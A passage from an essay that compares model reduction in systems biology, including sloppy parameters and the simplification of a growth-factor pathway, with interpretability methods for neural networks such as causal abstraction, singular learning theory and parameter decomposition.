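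This is good evidence of convergence, but in a very favourable case. Addition modulo a prime has so much mathematical structure that there may be few efficient ways to learn it, while the world that language models learn about may restrict the possible solutions much less. The result is also weak support for human-compatibility, because people can understand cosines and approximate remainders but don't use them to add.

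### When any algorithm fits

The main objection to causal abstraction is that passing its test reveals nothing about a network if the map from activity to variables can be as complicated as we like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, such a map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

The network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose its first layer only scrambles a, b and c, without losing any information, and later layers do all the adding. A powerful map can unscramble the numbers, calculate a + b and label the result S. When the researcher changes S to 9 and leaves c at 3, the map finds the activations for some input with a + b = 9 and c = 3. The network then outputs 12, which matches the algorithm. But the map could just as easily have calculated b + c, and the rival algorithm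 would have passed too. In both cases the map did the first addition, because the network had not yet added anything at that layer.

Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, assuming that networks encode features as directions in their activity. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against how well it matches. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map is a reasonable safeguard because it can't do much of the computation itself, but it may miss anything the network encodes in another way.

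In modular addition, this choice can affect which algorithms pass the test. A linear map can extract the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa) from the network's activity, but recovering the number a from a point on the circle takes a non-linear function. If only linear maps are allowed, an algorithm whose variables are points on circles could pass while one whose variables are whole numbers fails, even though both compute the same sum.

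Very simple networks can also have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs, and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of its activity. For instance, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

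### What the biologists' restrictions add

CLUE's maps are also linear, and it looks for the smallest closed set of variables. Together, these requirements determine what information the reduced model keeps, but not how to divide it into variables. Similarly, according to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, the smallest linear transducer for a behaviour is unique except for the choice of coordinates. Requiring a small linear description could therefore rule out many rival explanations of a network, but people would still have to find coordinates they can interpret.

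Pogudin and Zhang's non-negative sums make sense in biology because adding amounts of molecules usually gives the amount of something, but this reason doesn't carry over to neurons. Kuniya and Ohkubo describe an earlier method for merging ReLU neurons that also requires non-negative coefficients, because moving a negative multiplier into or out of a ReLU changes the result. The requirement keeps the calculation correct but doesn't make the merged neurons easier to understand.

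A method limited to non-negative sums could even miss the answer in modular addition. The coordinates of a point on a circle are negative as often as they are positive, so computing them from neurons that peak at different angles generally requires adding some activations and subtracting others.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it, or they could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The first option may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix one network, but it isn't enough to support the convergence claim of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

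## A growth-factor pathway cut from 48 parameters to four

Merging neurons and lumping molecules both reduce the number of variables in a model. Sloppy-model analysis starts from the parameters instead. It separates the combinations of parameters that strongly affect the output (stiff directions) from those that barely affect it (sloppy directions), so a modeller can discard the sloppy ones. The best-studied example is a model of how rat cells respond to two hormones.

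### Two hormones and one pathway

PC12 cells, which come from a rat tumour, divide when they receive the growth factor EGF, but prolonged exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into neurons. Both act through a chain of proteins that ends in Erk. EGF activates Erk briefly, while NGF keeps it active.

In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues modeled this pathway with 48 parameters, mostly rate constants and Michaelis constants (K_M). They report 28 rate equations and 68 measurements used to fit the model. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) count 29 equations in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, and White and colleagues count 63 measurements.

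The model matched the measurements, but the fit left individual parameters uncertain by factors ranging from 50 to a million. The model still made a successful prediction. Brown and colleagues had suspected that a side branch of the pathway, through a protein called PI3K, cut short Erk's response to EGF. They ran the model with 704 sets of parameters, all consistent with the data. To their surprise, it predicted that the response would still be brief without PI3K. They then blocked PI3K in real cells with a drug, and the response was brief.

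### Stiff and sloppy directions

A simple binding reaction shows how a model can predict well even when its parameters are very uncertain. Suppose a molecule binds at a rate set by k_on and comes off at a rate set by k_off, and the measurements depend only on the ratio of the two. Doubling both constants doesn't change the predictions, so the data can't determine either one. The data can still determine the ratio, because doubling only one constant does change the predictions.

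The Fisher information matrix finds such combinations in larger models. Let yₘ be the model's prediction for measurement m, σₘ the error in that measurement, and θᵢ the natural logarithm of parameter i. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the entry for parameters i and j is

Fᵢⱼ = Σₘ (1/σₘ²)·(∂yₘ/∂θᵢ)·(∂yₘ/∂θⱼ)

The parameter matrix in the tangent-kernel proposal has the same form. Each eigenvector of F is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue λ measures how tightly the data constrain that combination. The uncertainty in the combination's logarithm is about 1/√λ. If λ is 100, the data determine the combination to within about 10%. If λ is 1, the uncertainty is a factor of 2.7, and if λ is 0.01, it is a factor of about 22,000.

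Suppose we make one measurement of the binding reaction, and it changes by 10σ for each unit change in the logarithm of the ratio of the constants. The matrix then has 100 in both diagonal entries and −100 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 200, for the ratio, and 0, for the product.

In the growth-factor model, the stiffest parameter combination is roughly the ratio of the rates that switch off two proteins, Ras and Raf, to the rates that switch them on. Mutations in these proteins often cause disease, which suggests that the analysis found important control points. About 80% of the combinations were sloppy enough to vary by more than a factor of ten. The model stayed just as sloppy when the researchers fitted it to plentiful, error-free data generated by the model itself, so a shortage of data was not the only cause.

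### A spectrum without a gap

The model's 48 eigenvalues span more than 16 orders of magnitude and are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each is on average a little less than half the one before. Wherever a modeller draws the line between stiff and sloppy, the first parameter combination she discards will therefore matter almost as much as the last one she keeps.

White and colleagues explain that a system with a small parameter, by contrast, has a large gap between its important and unimportant eigenvalues, and that the gap widens as the parameter shrinks. When enzyme is scarce, for example, the small parameter is the ratio of the fast time to the slow time, and it separates the details that matter from those that don't.

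Strictly, "sloppy" refers to the even spread of a model's eigenvalues, so a model with many poorly determined parameters is not sloppy if its eigenvalues form two separate groups. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) point out that a typical sloppy model of a biological network remains sloppy when all its rate constants are set to one, so the spread does not come mainly from differences in speed. Transtrum and colleagues cite the same even spread in 17 systems biology models, and it also appears in models of particle accelerators and insect flight.

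### Following a direction to its edge

The sloppiest direction usually mixes many of the parameters, so a modeller can't simply delete it. Transtrum and Qiu solve this with the manifold boundary approximation method.

A graph of the model's predictions has one axis for each quantity of interest. Each setting of the parameters gives one point, and all possible settings together form a surface called the model manifold. The surface has edges because the predictions usually stay finite even when a parameter goes to zero or infinity. It is long in the stiff directions and extremely thin in the sloppy ones, so an edge is usually close by. A model on that edge has fewer parameters but makes almost the same predictions.

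The method finds the edge and removes one parameter at a time:

1. Calculate the Fisher information matrix at the fitted parameter values, and find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Starting in that direction, follow a geodesic, which is the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface. Stop when the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. By then the complicated combination has usually become a simple one, with a few parameters heading for zero or infinity.
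3. Work out what happens to the equations in that limit. This gives a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Fit the new model to the predictions of the original.
5. Repeat until removing another parameter would cause too large an error.

In one such limit, a rate constant k and a Michaelis constant K_M both go to infinity while their ratio stays the same. If A and B are the concentrations of two proteins, the reaction rate simplifies:

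k·A·B/(K_M + A) → (k/K_M)·A·B

For example, suppose A and B are both 1. The original formula gives a rate of 0.91 if k and K_M are both 10, and 0.999 if both are 1,000. The simplified formula gives 1 in both cases. Transtrum and Qiu stress that taking this limit means only that the chosen predictions don't require the constants to be finite, not that the real constants are huge.

For a single enzyme, the method recovers the Michaelis–Menten law. But from a different starting point it reaches another edge, where the enzyme never releases the substrate unchanged. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (2016) describes a similar ambiguity, in which a model could be simplified by taking one parameter to either 0 or 1. The method also needs some supervision. Transtrum and Qiu had to intervene twice while reducing the growth-factor model because the geodesic curved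 away from the edge.

### Four questions, four models

Transtrum and Qiu reduced the growth-factor model for four sets of quantities of interest, each narrower than the last:

| What the model must reproduce | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| All the proteins, in the original experiments | 18 |
| The six proteins measured in those experiments | 12 |
| Erk's response to EGF and to NGF | 6 |
| Erk's response to EGF | 4 |

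Most of the discarded parameters are clearly connected to the change in the question. Of the six that disappear between the first model and the second, three belong to the PI3K branch, where nobody had taken measurements. A fourth sets how quickly NGF leaves its receptor. A fifth sets the overall level of the protein P90/Rsk, which doesn't matter because halving it and doubling the pathway's sensitivity to the protein leaves Erk unchanged. Removing the sixth merges Erk with Mek, the protein before it in the chain. Later, when NGF is no longer part of the question, two parameters from a branch that only NGF activates are also removed.

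The 12-parameter model has six equations and is no longer sloppy. It replaces a four-step chain of reactions leading to Erk with a single link, whose strength is a combination of seven of the original parameters. The formula for this combination is known, so a biologist can calculate how a mutation or drug that alters one of the seven would affect the link. Many other automatic methods produce a small model without this connection to the original.

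The result doesn't usually depend on exactly when the measurements are made, but it can change a great deal with the choice of proteins, so the four-parameter model falls far short of a natural latent. Narrowing the question removed parameters without requiring new ones, which is somewhat encouraging. This is partly because each reduction started from the previous model. But the 12-parameter model is the same one that Transtrum and Qiu had earlier derived from the full model.

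A related method preserves a biological function instead of a particular set of curves. In *Untangling the hairball*, Proulx-Giraldeau, Rademaker and François (2017) score how well a network performs that function, then try multiplying or dividing its parameters by ten, singly and in pairs. If a change leaves the score the same or improves it, they take that change to its limit. They reduced a model of how immune cells recognise foreign molecules from nearly a hundred rates to two parameters. They also found similar working parts in different models of the same process, which are hard to see by comparing the full equations.

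### Two circuits that fit one curve

When EGF arrives and stays, Erk's activity rises and then falls most of the way back, which is called adaptation. Four numbers roughly describe the curve: the time to the peak, the peak's width, its height and the final level. An exhaustive search of three-component networks had found that those capable of adaptation fall into two groups. In one, the output activates something that then suppresses the output (negative feedback). In the other, the input activates both the output and something that suppresses the output (an incoherent feed-forward loop).

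Transtrum and Qiu reduced a 12-parameter model of each design to four parameters. Both reduced models reproduced the curve within the stated error. Simpler, less accurate versions with two parameters show why. Let I be the input, C the output and B the strength of the suppression. In both designs, as long as C stays below its maximum,

dC/dt = a·I − B·C

The designs differ only in what makes B grow:

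- Negative feedback: dB/dt = b·C
- Feed-forward: dB/dt = b·I

C rises at first because little is suppressing it, then falls as B builds up and suppresses it. This happens in both designs, so someone who sees only C can't tell what is driving B.

The two-parameter curves are similar but not identical. With I = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, and both B and C starting at zero, the output peaks at about 0.82 with feedback and 0.54 with feed-forward. After 10 units of time it has fallen to 0.16 and 0.05. The four-parameter versions are flexible enough to make up for such differences. An experimenter could still distinguish the designs by holding C at zero, since B would then stay constant with feedback but keep rising with feed-forward. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of intervention to test an algorithm.

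The full growth-factor model contains both kinds of loop. When Transtrum and Qiu reduced it to two parameters, they obtained exactly the feedback equations, with Erk as C and a rescaled P90/Rsk as B. The equations are easy to understand, but one of the two parameters combines 16 constants and the amounts of five proteins. The feed-forward design also fits the Erk curve, so the curve alone could not have identified the feedback design. That information came from the wiring of the original model. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) argues more generally that sloppiness helps a model predict but weakens the link between a good fit and the mechanism, and recommends comparing such models with simpler ones.

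### Five experiments that broke the model

One way to deal with sloppy parameters is to measure them more precisely. Apgar and colleagues searched about 164,000 possible experiments on the growth-factor pathway and selected five that, assuming the model was correct, would together determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. No single experiment could do this, but the five could in combination because each left different parameter combinations undetermined.

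White and colleagues tested what would happen if it wasn't. In place of the real cell, they used their expanded version of the model, which has 70 parameters because it includes the full steps of each enzyme reaction. The test had three stages:

1. They simulated the original experiments with the 48-parameter model, added random noise, and fitted the 70-parameter model to the results. The two models therefore agreed on the original experiments.
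2. They simulated the five new experiments with the 70-parameter model, again with noise.
3. They fitted the 48-parameter model to these new data.

The new data had 7,000 points. If the 48-parameter model had been adequate, the sum of its squared errors, measured in units of the noise, would have been about 7,000. The sum was usually more than 100,000 and never less than 96,000.

The parameters were now much better determined, with an estimated uncertainty under 40%, but the model had lost its predictive power. White and colleagues had assumed that experimenters could measure each protein's activity to within 10%, but allowing for the model's own errors raised the effective uncertainty to about 40%. A range of one standard deviation either way then covered almost every possible outcome.

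The reason is that the new experiments also depended on details that the smaller model left out. In the new conditions, the 70-parameter model had about 60 eigenvalues above 1, so any adequate model would need about 60 parameters. Apgar and colleagues had chosen experiments that made the 48-parameter model's sloppy directions matter, which also made some of the missing details matter. If a small parameter had separated the important details from the unimportant ones, the missing details could have stayed far below the threshold, but a sloppy system has no such gap.

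White and colleagues found a similar effect outside the 70-parameter model, in real data on how mouse gut cells survive two unequal doses of radiation. A six-parameter model fitted to 19 experiments correctly predicted that the order of the doses mattered. When the researchers added experiments chosen to determine its parameters, bringing the total to 35, the model fitted poorly and could no longer predict the effect of the order.

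White and colleagues accept that a poor fit can be useful if it leads biologists to a missing mechanism, but they object to treating precise parameters as the goal. They suggest choosing experiments that depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the prediction a biologist wants to make, and comparing several models with different amounts of detail. The test gives a reason for caution in the search for abstractions, because a summary can work well under familiar conditions and fail under new ones, with nothing in the original data to indicate where it will stop working.

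### Can a change of coordinates remove sloppiness?

The eigenvalues depend on how the modeller writes the parameters. For example, Transtrum and colleagues note that changing the unit of a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz multiplies the corresponding row and column of the matrix by 1,000 but doesn't affect any prediction. If such a change can make a model sloppy, sloppiness might only reflect how the model is written.

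The philosopher David Freeborn's *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) gives the stronger example of fitting a polynomial to data between 0 and 1. The powers of x have similar shapes over this range, so one can largely substitute for another. For a polynomial of degree five with evenly spread measurements, the largest eigenvalue is about 15 million times the smallest. But we can write the same polynomial as a sum of Legendre polynomials, which are combinations of powers chosen to avoid this overlap. With suitable scaling, all the eigenvalues are then equal.

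Using logarithms solves the problem of units, because multiplying a parameter by 1,000 only adds a constant to its logarithm, but it doesn't answer Freeborn's example. The better reply, which he also describes, is to measure the width of the model manifold along geodesics instead of using eigenvalues. Renaming or mixing the parameters doesn't change the manifold, so its widths stay the same. In sloppy models these widths also shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. If a width is much smaller than the measurement error, a modeller can push the corresponding parameter combination to its limit without any noticeable effect.

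I think this reply works for the growth-factor model, whose predictions have limits. It also explains what is wrong with the polynomial. If its coefficients can take any value, the surface has no edges, so by this standard the polynomial isn't sloppy. But the widths still depend on which predictions the modeller includes and how precise the measurements are, so sloppiness isn't a property of the model alone.

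### Does sloppiness explain why science works?

Transtrum and colleagues make a much bigger claim, that sloppiness is the underlying reason people can understand a complicated universe. They give the example of diffusion, where particles in different fluids can move very differently from moment to moment, but after many steps only their average drift and rate of spreading matter. If most systems are like this, scientists can find simple theories without knowing most of the details. This is close to Wentworth's abstractability claim.

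Freeborn objects that the argument is conditional. If a system is sloppy, a simple model of it exists, but this doesn't explain why so many real systems are sloppy. In his view, the argument replaces the question of why science succeeds with a narrower one, so it only partly explains that success.

The best answer so far relies on smoothness. Suppose a model's prediction at time t is

y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …

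where the parameters determine the coefficients, every coefficient is between −1 and 1, and t is between −0.5 and 0.5. The tenth-power term can't change the prediction by more than 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. However many parameters the model has, they can noticeably affect only the first few terms. Quinn and colleagues review proofs that conditions of this kind force the widths of the manifold to shrink rapidly. Put another way, once we have measured a smooth curve at a few points, it has little room to move between them. This also helps explain how a model with poorly known parameters can make good predictions, provided they lie, in effect, between existing measurements.

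Freeborn accepts that this is progress but says it raises the further question of why real systems should meet the smoothness conditions. The proofs also don't cover some sloppy models, including standard ones in physics. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) says it is an open question why sloppiness is so common. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), a study of a power generator, says the geometric approach doesn't explain why the pattern should hold or when it should fail.

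A defender can reply that every scientific explanation has to stop somewhere and that smoothness is a modest assumption. Freeborn grants that this reply is reasonable. But most of the evidence comes from models that scientists chose to write down, so it has the same weakness as the evidence from gene circuits in a textbook.

His other objection is that a successful reduction doesn't show that the original model has the right form. A reduced model can remain reliable if the sloppy parameters turn out to have different values, or if a more detailed model reduces to the same equations, but it may be wrong if the original model has the wrong form. Newton's law of gravity made excellent predictions, and astronomers could have patched it when it began to fail, but general relativity, which replaced it, rests on different assumptions. Similarly, the four-parameter model of Erk would still work despite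 large errors in most of the 48 original parameters, but it could give the wrong mechanism if the original wiring diagram had left out an important connection.

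## Image classifiers: most parameter directions barely matter

Most parameters in the growth-factor model were constants of known reactions, whereas a neural network can have millions of parameters, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Trained networks are sloppy too, but a combination of weights can have no effect for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Discarding the sloppy directions therefore may not leave a few combinations that researchers can interpret.

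### Real labels and random labels

Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, trained a network with 7,154 parameters on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and then estimated its Fisher information matrix. The eigenvalues fell quickly from the largest to the smallest, so most directions were sloppy. They also trained the network on digits with random labels and on random images. It could memorise these data, but doing so took nearly all of its parameters, so the eigenvalues hardly fell.

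Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, studied a network with about 270,000 parameters that sorts the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. After training, it had ten large eigenvalues, matching the number of categories. The rest were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale across thousands of directions, as in the growth-factor model. This spread developed during training, as medium-sized eigenvalues became rarer and small ones more common. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the trend reversed.

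Both cases used the same architecture and photographs, so the network's sloppiness depends partly on how the labels relate to the images.

### A shared path of predictions

In 2024, Jialin Mao and others compared the predictions of many different networks as they trained. At any moment, a network assigns each image a probability for every category. With 50,000 images and ten categories, 450,000 of these probabilities can vary independently, so training traces a path through a space of 450,000 dimensions. The path starts where all categories are equally likely and moves towards the correct answers.

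The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights and differed in architecture and training method, but their paths lay close to the same thin surface. By the researchers' measure, a map with two dimensions preserved 71% of the structure of distances between the points, and one with 50 dimensions preserved 98%.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that the task causes the sloppiness. Their main clue is that linear models trained directly on the pixels sweep out a similar surface, although they don't fit the data perfectly. In many sloppy models, smoothness limits the possible predictions, but this can't explain sloppiness in deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit random labels.

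Linear models are simple enough to analyse exactly. The error on the training images splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvalue λᵢ of a matrix that measures how similar the images are to one another. After t steps of gradient descent with step size α, the fraction of each part that remains is

(1 − αλᵢ)ᵗ

Suppose α is 0.5 and the three eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After 10 steps, 0.1% of the first part remains, 60% of the second and 95% of the third. Even after 100 steps, 61% of the third part remains. The eigenvalues of real images, text and sounds span a very large range, so for a long time training changes the predictions in only a few directions. More training steps and larger random starting weights both spread the paths over more dimensions.

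This analysis may also explain the results with random labels. It assumes that a linear rule generates the correct answers, which therefore depend mostly on the strongest patterns in the images. Random labels don't depend on those patterns, so the network has to learn from the weak patterns too.

The shared surface is evidence that networks converge in what they predict, but only weak evidence that they share concepts. A linear model that adds up weighted pixels has nothing resembling a concept of a dog, yet its predictions follow a similar path.

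### Two weights that act as one

The smallest possible example of a network with two layers has one weight in each:

f = w₁·w₂·x

Only the product of the weights affects the output. If we raise w₁ and lower w₂ by the right amount, nothing changes. The Fisher information matrix has these eigenvalues:

S·(w₁² + w₂²) and 0

Here S is the sum of x² over the data, divided by the variance of the measurement error. The zero appears whether the network has learned to multiply by 6 or by 600. It shows that the network applies its weights one after the other, which we already knew from its design.

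The other eigenvalue is also a poor guide. It is 13S with weights of 2 and 3 and 37S with weights of 1 and 6, although both networks multiply by 6.

Larger networks have many flat directions of this kind. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network's output doesn't change. Every hidden ReLU unit therefore adds at least one flat direction, whatever it detects.

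### Where flat directions come from

Redundant weights are only one source of flatness. Bauer and colleagues also analysed a linear recurrent network with 100 neurons and 10,000 connections between them. Redundancy accounted for 9,900 flat directions, since adjusting the output weights could cancel the effect of changes along them. The remaining 100 directions still had eigenvalues spanning about five orders of magnitude.

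The data can also make a direction flat. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on those images, but that weight may matter for an image with a bright corner. As Feder and colleagues point out, the Fisher information matrix of a linear model depends on the inputs and not on the weights. Its flat directions therefore depend on the dataset. Feder and colleagues saw no reason to expect the matrix's eigenvalues to be very unequal, but Mao and colleagues' measurements show that in real data they usually are.

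Flat directions that come from learned structure are the ones that matter for interpretation. Suppose a network learns to recognise cars by their shape, and the weights that carry colour information to the output shrink to zero. Changing the weights that detect colour then has no effect on the output, even though the cars come in many colours. This flat direction shows that the network has learned to classify cars without using colour.

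Researchers can partly separate the three sources by experiment. Redundancy of the w₁·w₂ kind exists before training and for every input. Flatness due to the data changes when the inputs change, and flatness due to learned structure develops during training and depends on the labels. Shuffling the labels showed that learning affects the spectrum as a whole, but it did not identify which of the thousands of flat directions came from learning.

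Even then, a flat direction may not correspond to a removable part. Bauer and colleagues say that sloppy directions generally don't line up with a system's components. In their example, a sloppy network of genes in fly embryos loses performance if a gene is knocked out, even if all the other parameters readjust.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats flatness as a measure of simplicity. A model is singular wherever its Fisher information matrix has a zero eigenvalue, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) notes that this includes neural networks of virtually any architecture. The theory's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

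V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction.

If the network f should multiply by 6, the acceptable weights form a narrow strip along the curve w₁·w₂ = 6. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the curve, so dividing ε by 100 makes the strip ten times narrower, which gives λ = ½. In general, each independent direction adds ½ to λ if the loss rises as the square of the distance, ¼ if it rises as the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is completely flat.

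*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smoothly rewriting the parameters doesn't change λ. For example, λ is ½ for weights of 2 and 3 and for weights of 1 and 6, although the eigenvalues differ. λ can also detect constraints that the Fisher information matrix misses. If the network should output zero and both weights are zero, changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, so both eigenvalues are zero. But changing both weights does affect it, and λ is still ½.

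The theory predicts that Bayesian learning, which updates the probability of each parameter setting as data arrive, will trade accuracy against simplicity. After n examples, the probability of a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL)·n^(−λ)

Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 15 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. The simpler solution is more probable until the learner has seen about 55,000 examples, after which the more accurate one is more probable. *Patterning* (2026) points out that if the losses are equal, λ determines which algorithm learning favours.

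On episode 31 of the AXRP podcast, the mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguished "boring" flatness from the kind that interests him. The boring kind comes from generic symmetries, such as rescaling a ReLU unit. The interesting kind varies between solutions because they model the data in different ways.

### Estimating the coefficient

For some simple designs, including deep linear networks, mathematicians have derived learning coefficients exactly, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). For other networks, researchers use an estimator introduced by Lau and others:

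1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Take many small gradient steps with added noise. The weights wander, but stay near their starting values and favour settings with low loss.
3. Average the increase in loss along the way, and multiply it by a constant that reflects how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for the result when the loss is a sum of squares:

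estimate = ½·Σᵢ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ)

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. The number s grows with the preference for low loss and with the distance the weights may move. Any direction with an eigenvalue well above 1/s counts as about ½.

The estimate is hard to interpret for a sloppy network because it depends on the scale s that the researcher chooses. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, it is 0.75 when s is 100, 1.25 when s is 10,000 and 1.5 when s is a million. The estimate would level off over a wide range of s if there were a large gap between the important eigenvalues and the rest, but evenly spread eigenvalues have no such gap.

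The estimates do detect changes during training. Murfet describes an experiment on transformers with about three million parameters in which training fell into four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss alone.

Ji and colleagues compared this kind of geometry with a known mechanism in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for closing nested brackets in the right order, then measured the geometry of all 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) at 154 points in training. With its usual settings, the estimator would have moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the researchers sampled only where the predictions stayed the same.

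Changes between checkpoints in the sum of a component's Fisher eigenvalues correlated at 0.51 with changes in how much the task depended on that component, largely because of a trend shared by the whole model. The number of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it didn't track the growth of circuit components that had already formed. The geometry can help researchers notice when something is changing, but they still need interventions to find out what a component does.

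### Exact and approximate singularities

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a researcher who admires much of this work, argues that the theory's assumptions don't fit real networks. The theorems hold when the number of parameters is fixed and the amount of data goes to infinity. In the worst case, the amount of data needed for them to apply grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

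The theorems also require the singularities to be exact. Suppose the loss is u² + 0.000001·v², with u and v between −1 and 1. For any ε well above a millionth, v is effectively free and λ appears to be ½. In the limit the theory describes, v counts as much as u, and λ is 1. The limiting value is correct but irrelevant to anyone who can't measure such small differences in loss.

The essay gives a more realistic example in which a network learns to write a large matrix as a product of two others. In a trained network's weight matrices, the singular values, which measure the strengths of independent patterns, fall gradually. If the i-th is proportional to i^(−0.4), which is typical, the hundredth is 16% of the first, and the next is only 0.4% smaller, so there is no natural cutoff after which to treat the rest as zero. The author reports that imposing a cutoff anyway gives the wrong rate of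 growth for the theory's main quantity as data accumulate.

Murfet concedes part of this in the interview with Filan. He says the theory is asymptotic, that nobody has rigorously connected it to ordinary gradient-based training, and that its relevance to very large models is uncertain. He defends the theory by pointing to experiments, since it led researchers to look for stages in small transformers, and they found them. The essay's author accepts such experiments but thinks they measure general quantities from statistical physics that don't depend on singularities.

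I think the objection holds against the theorems but not the measurements. The estimate by Ji and colleagues still describes how tightly the data constrain a component at a stated scale. But in a real network, the exactly flat directions are mostly uninteresting, and those that reflect learning are usually only approximately flat.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Another approach is to choose new coordinates that leave out the flat directions. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and others proposed the local interaction basis, which removes directions in a layer's activity that don't affect the next layer and aligns the rest with the patterns that do. In networks for modular addition and CIFAR-10, its features had fewer interactions than principal components did, but it brought no substantial improvement in language models.

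Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. A network doesn't use all its weights on every input, so a direction that is flat for one image or word may matter for another. Researchers look for parts of the weights that they can remove on the inputs where the network doesn't use them. Removal also avoids the problem with w₁·w₂, because setting w₁ to zero makes the product zero whether the weights were 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

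*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the two early versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes, keeps the top few and trains them to reproduce the output. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method is computationally demanding. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses much simpler components and learns to predict which ones are needed for each input. These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some spread over several neurons or layers.

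Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, plus a small remainder. Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming activity and writes one pattern to the output.
2. Train a second network to give every piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token.
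3. Shrink the pieces by varying amounts. A piece with importance 1 has to stay, and one with importance 0 can shrink to nothing.
4. Adjust the pieces so that the output hardly changes, both for random combinations of shrinkage and for combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.
5. Penalise the total importance, so that each token needs few pieces, and penalise pieces that many tokens need.

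The fourth step is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both is harmless but removing one is not, so VPD has to count both as important.

The method used about 10,000 pieces in total, with an average of 205 needed for each token. When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original limit, the method still used about the same number. Many pieces had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". One pair directed attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, and removing one of the two sharply reduced that attention.

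The reconstruction is much less impressive. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Using only the important pieces raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, about where the original model was after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces were fairly robust to 20 rounds of searching for the most damaging combination, but not to 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. They also saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated computations.

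The results were worse in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three language models. They showed an AI judge four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For VPD, the judge was right 37% of the time in GPT-2, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B.

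The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each piece of the weights to a feature in the network's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, instead of the model's final output. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

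Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 matrices of GPT-2 and recovered much of a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that hasn't been repeated. The method found a piece for "token after a name" but not one for the more specific "token after John", and several similar pieces remain only partly understood. ASPD drops VPD's requirement that the pieces survive arbitrary combinations of removals. Its pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think they are the network's own mechanisms.

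### Writing down a smaller network

Transtrum and Qiu derived equations with fewer parameters, each a known combination of the original ones. VPD doesn't reduce the whole model in this way, though its description is small for any one token. Its 10,000 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they replace.

The manifold boundary method has at least been tried on a single artificial neuron. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* starts with a neuron that has two inputs:

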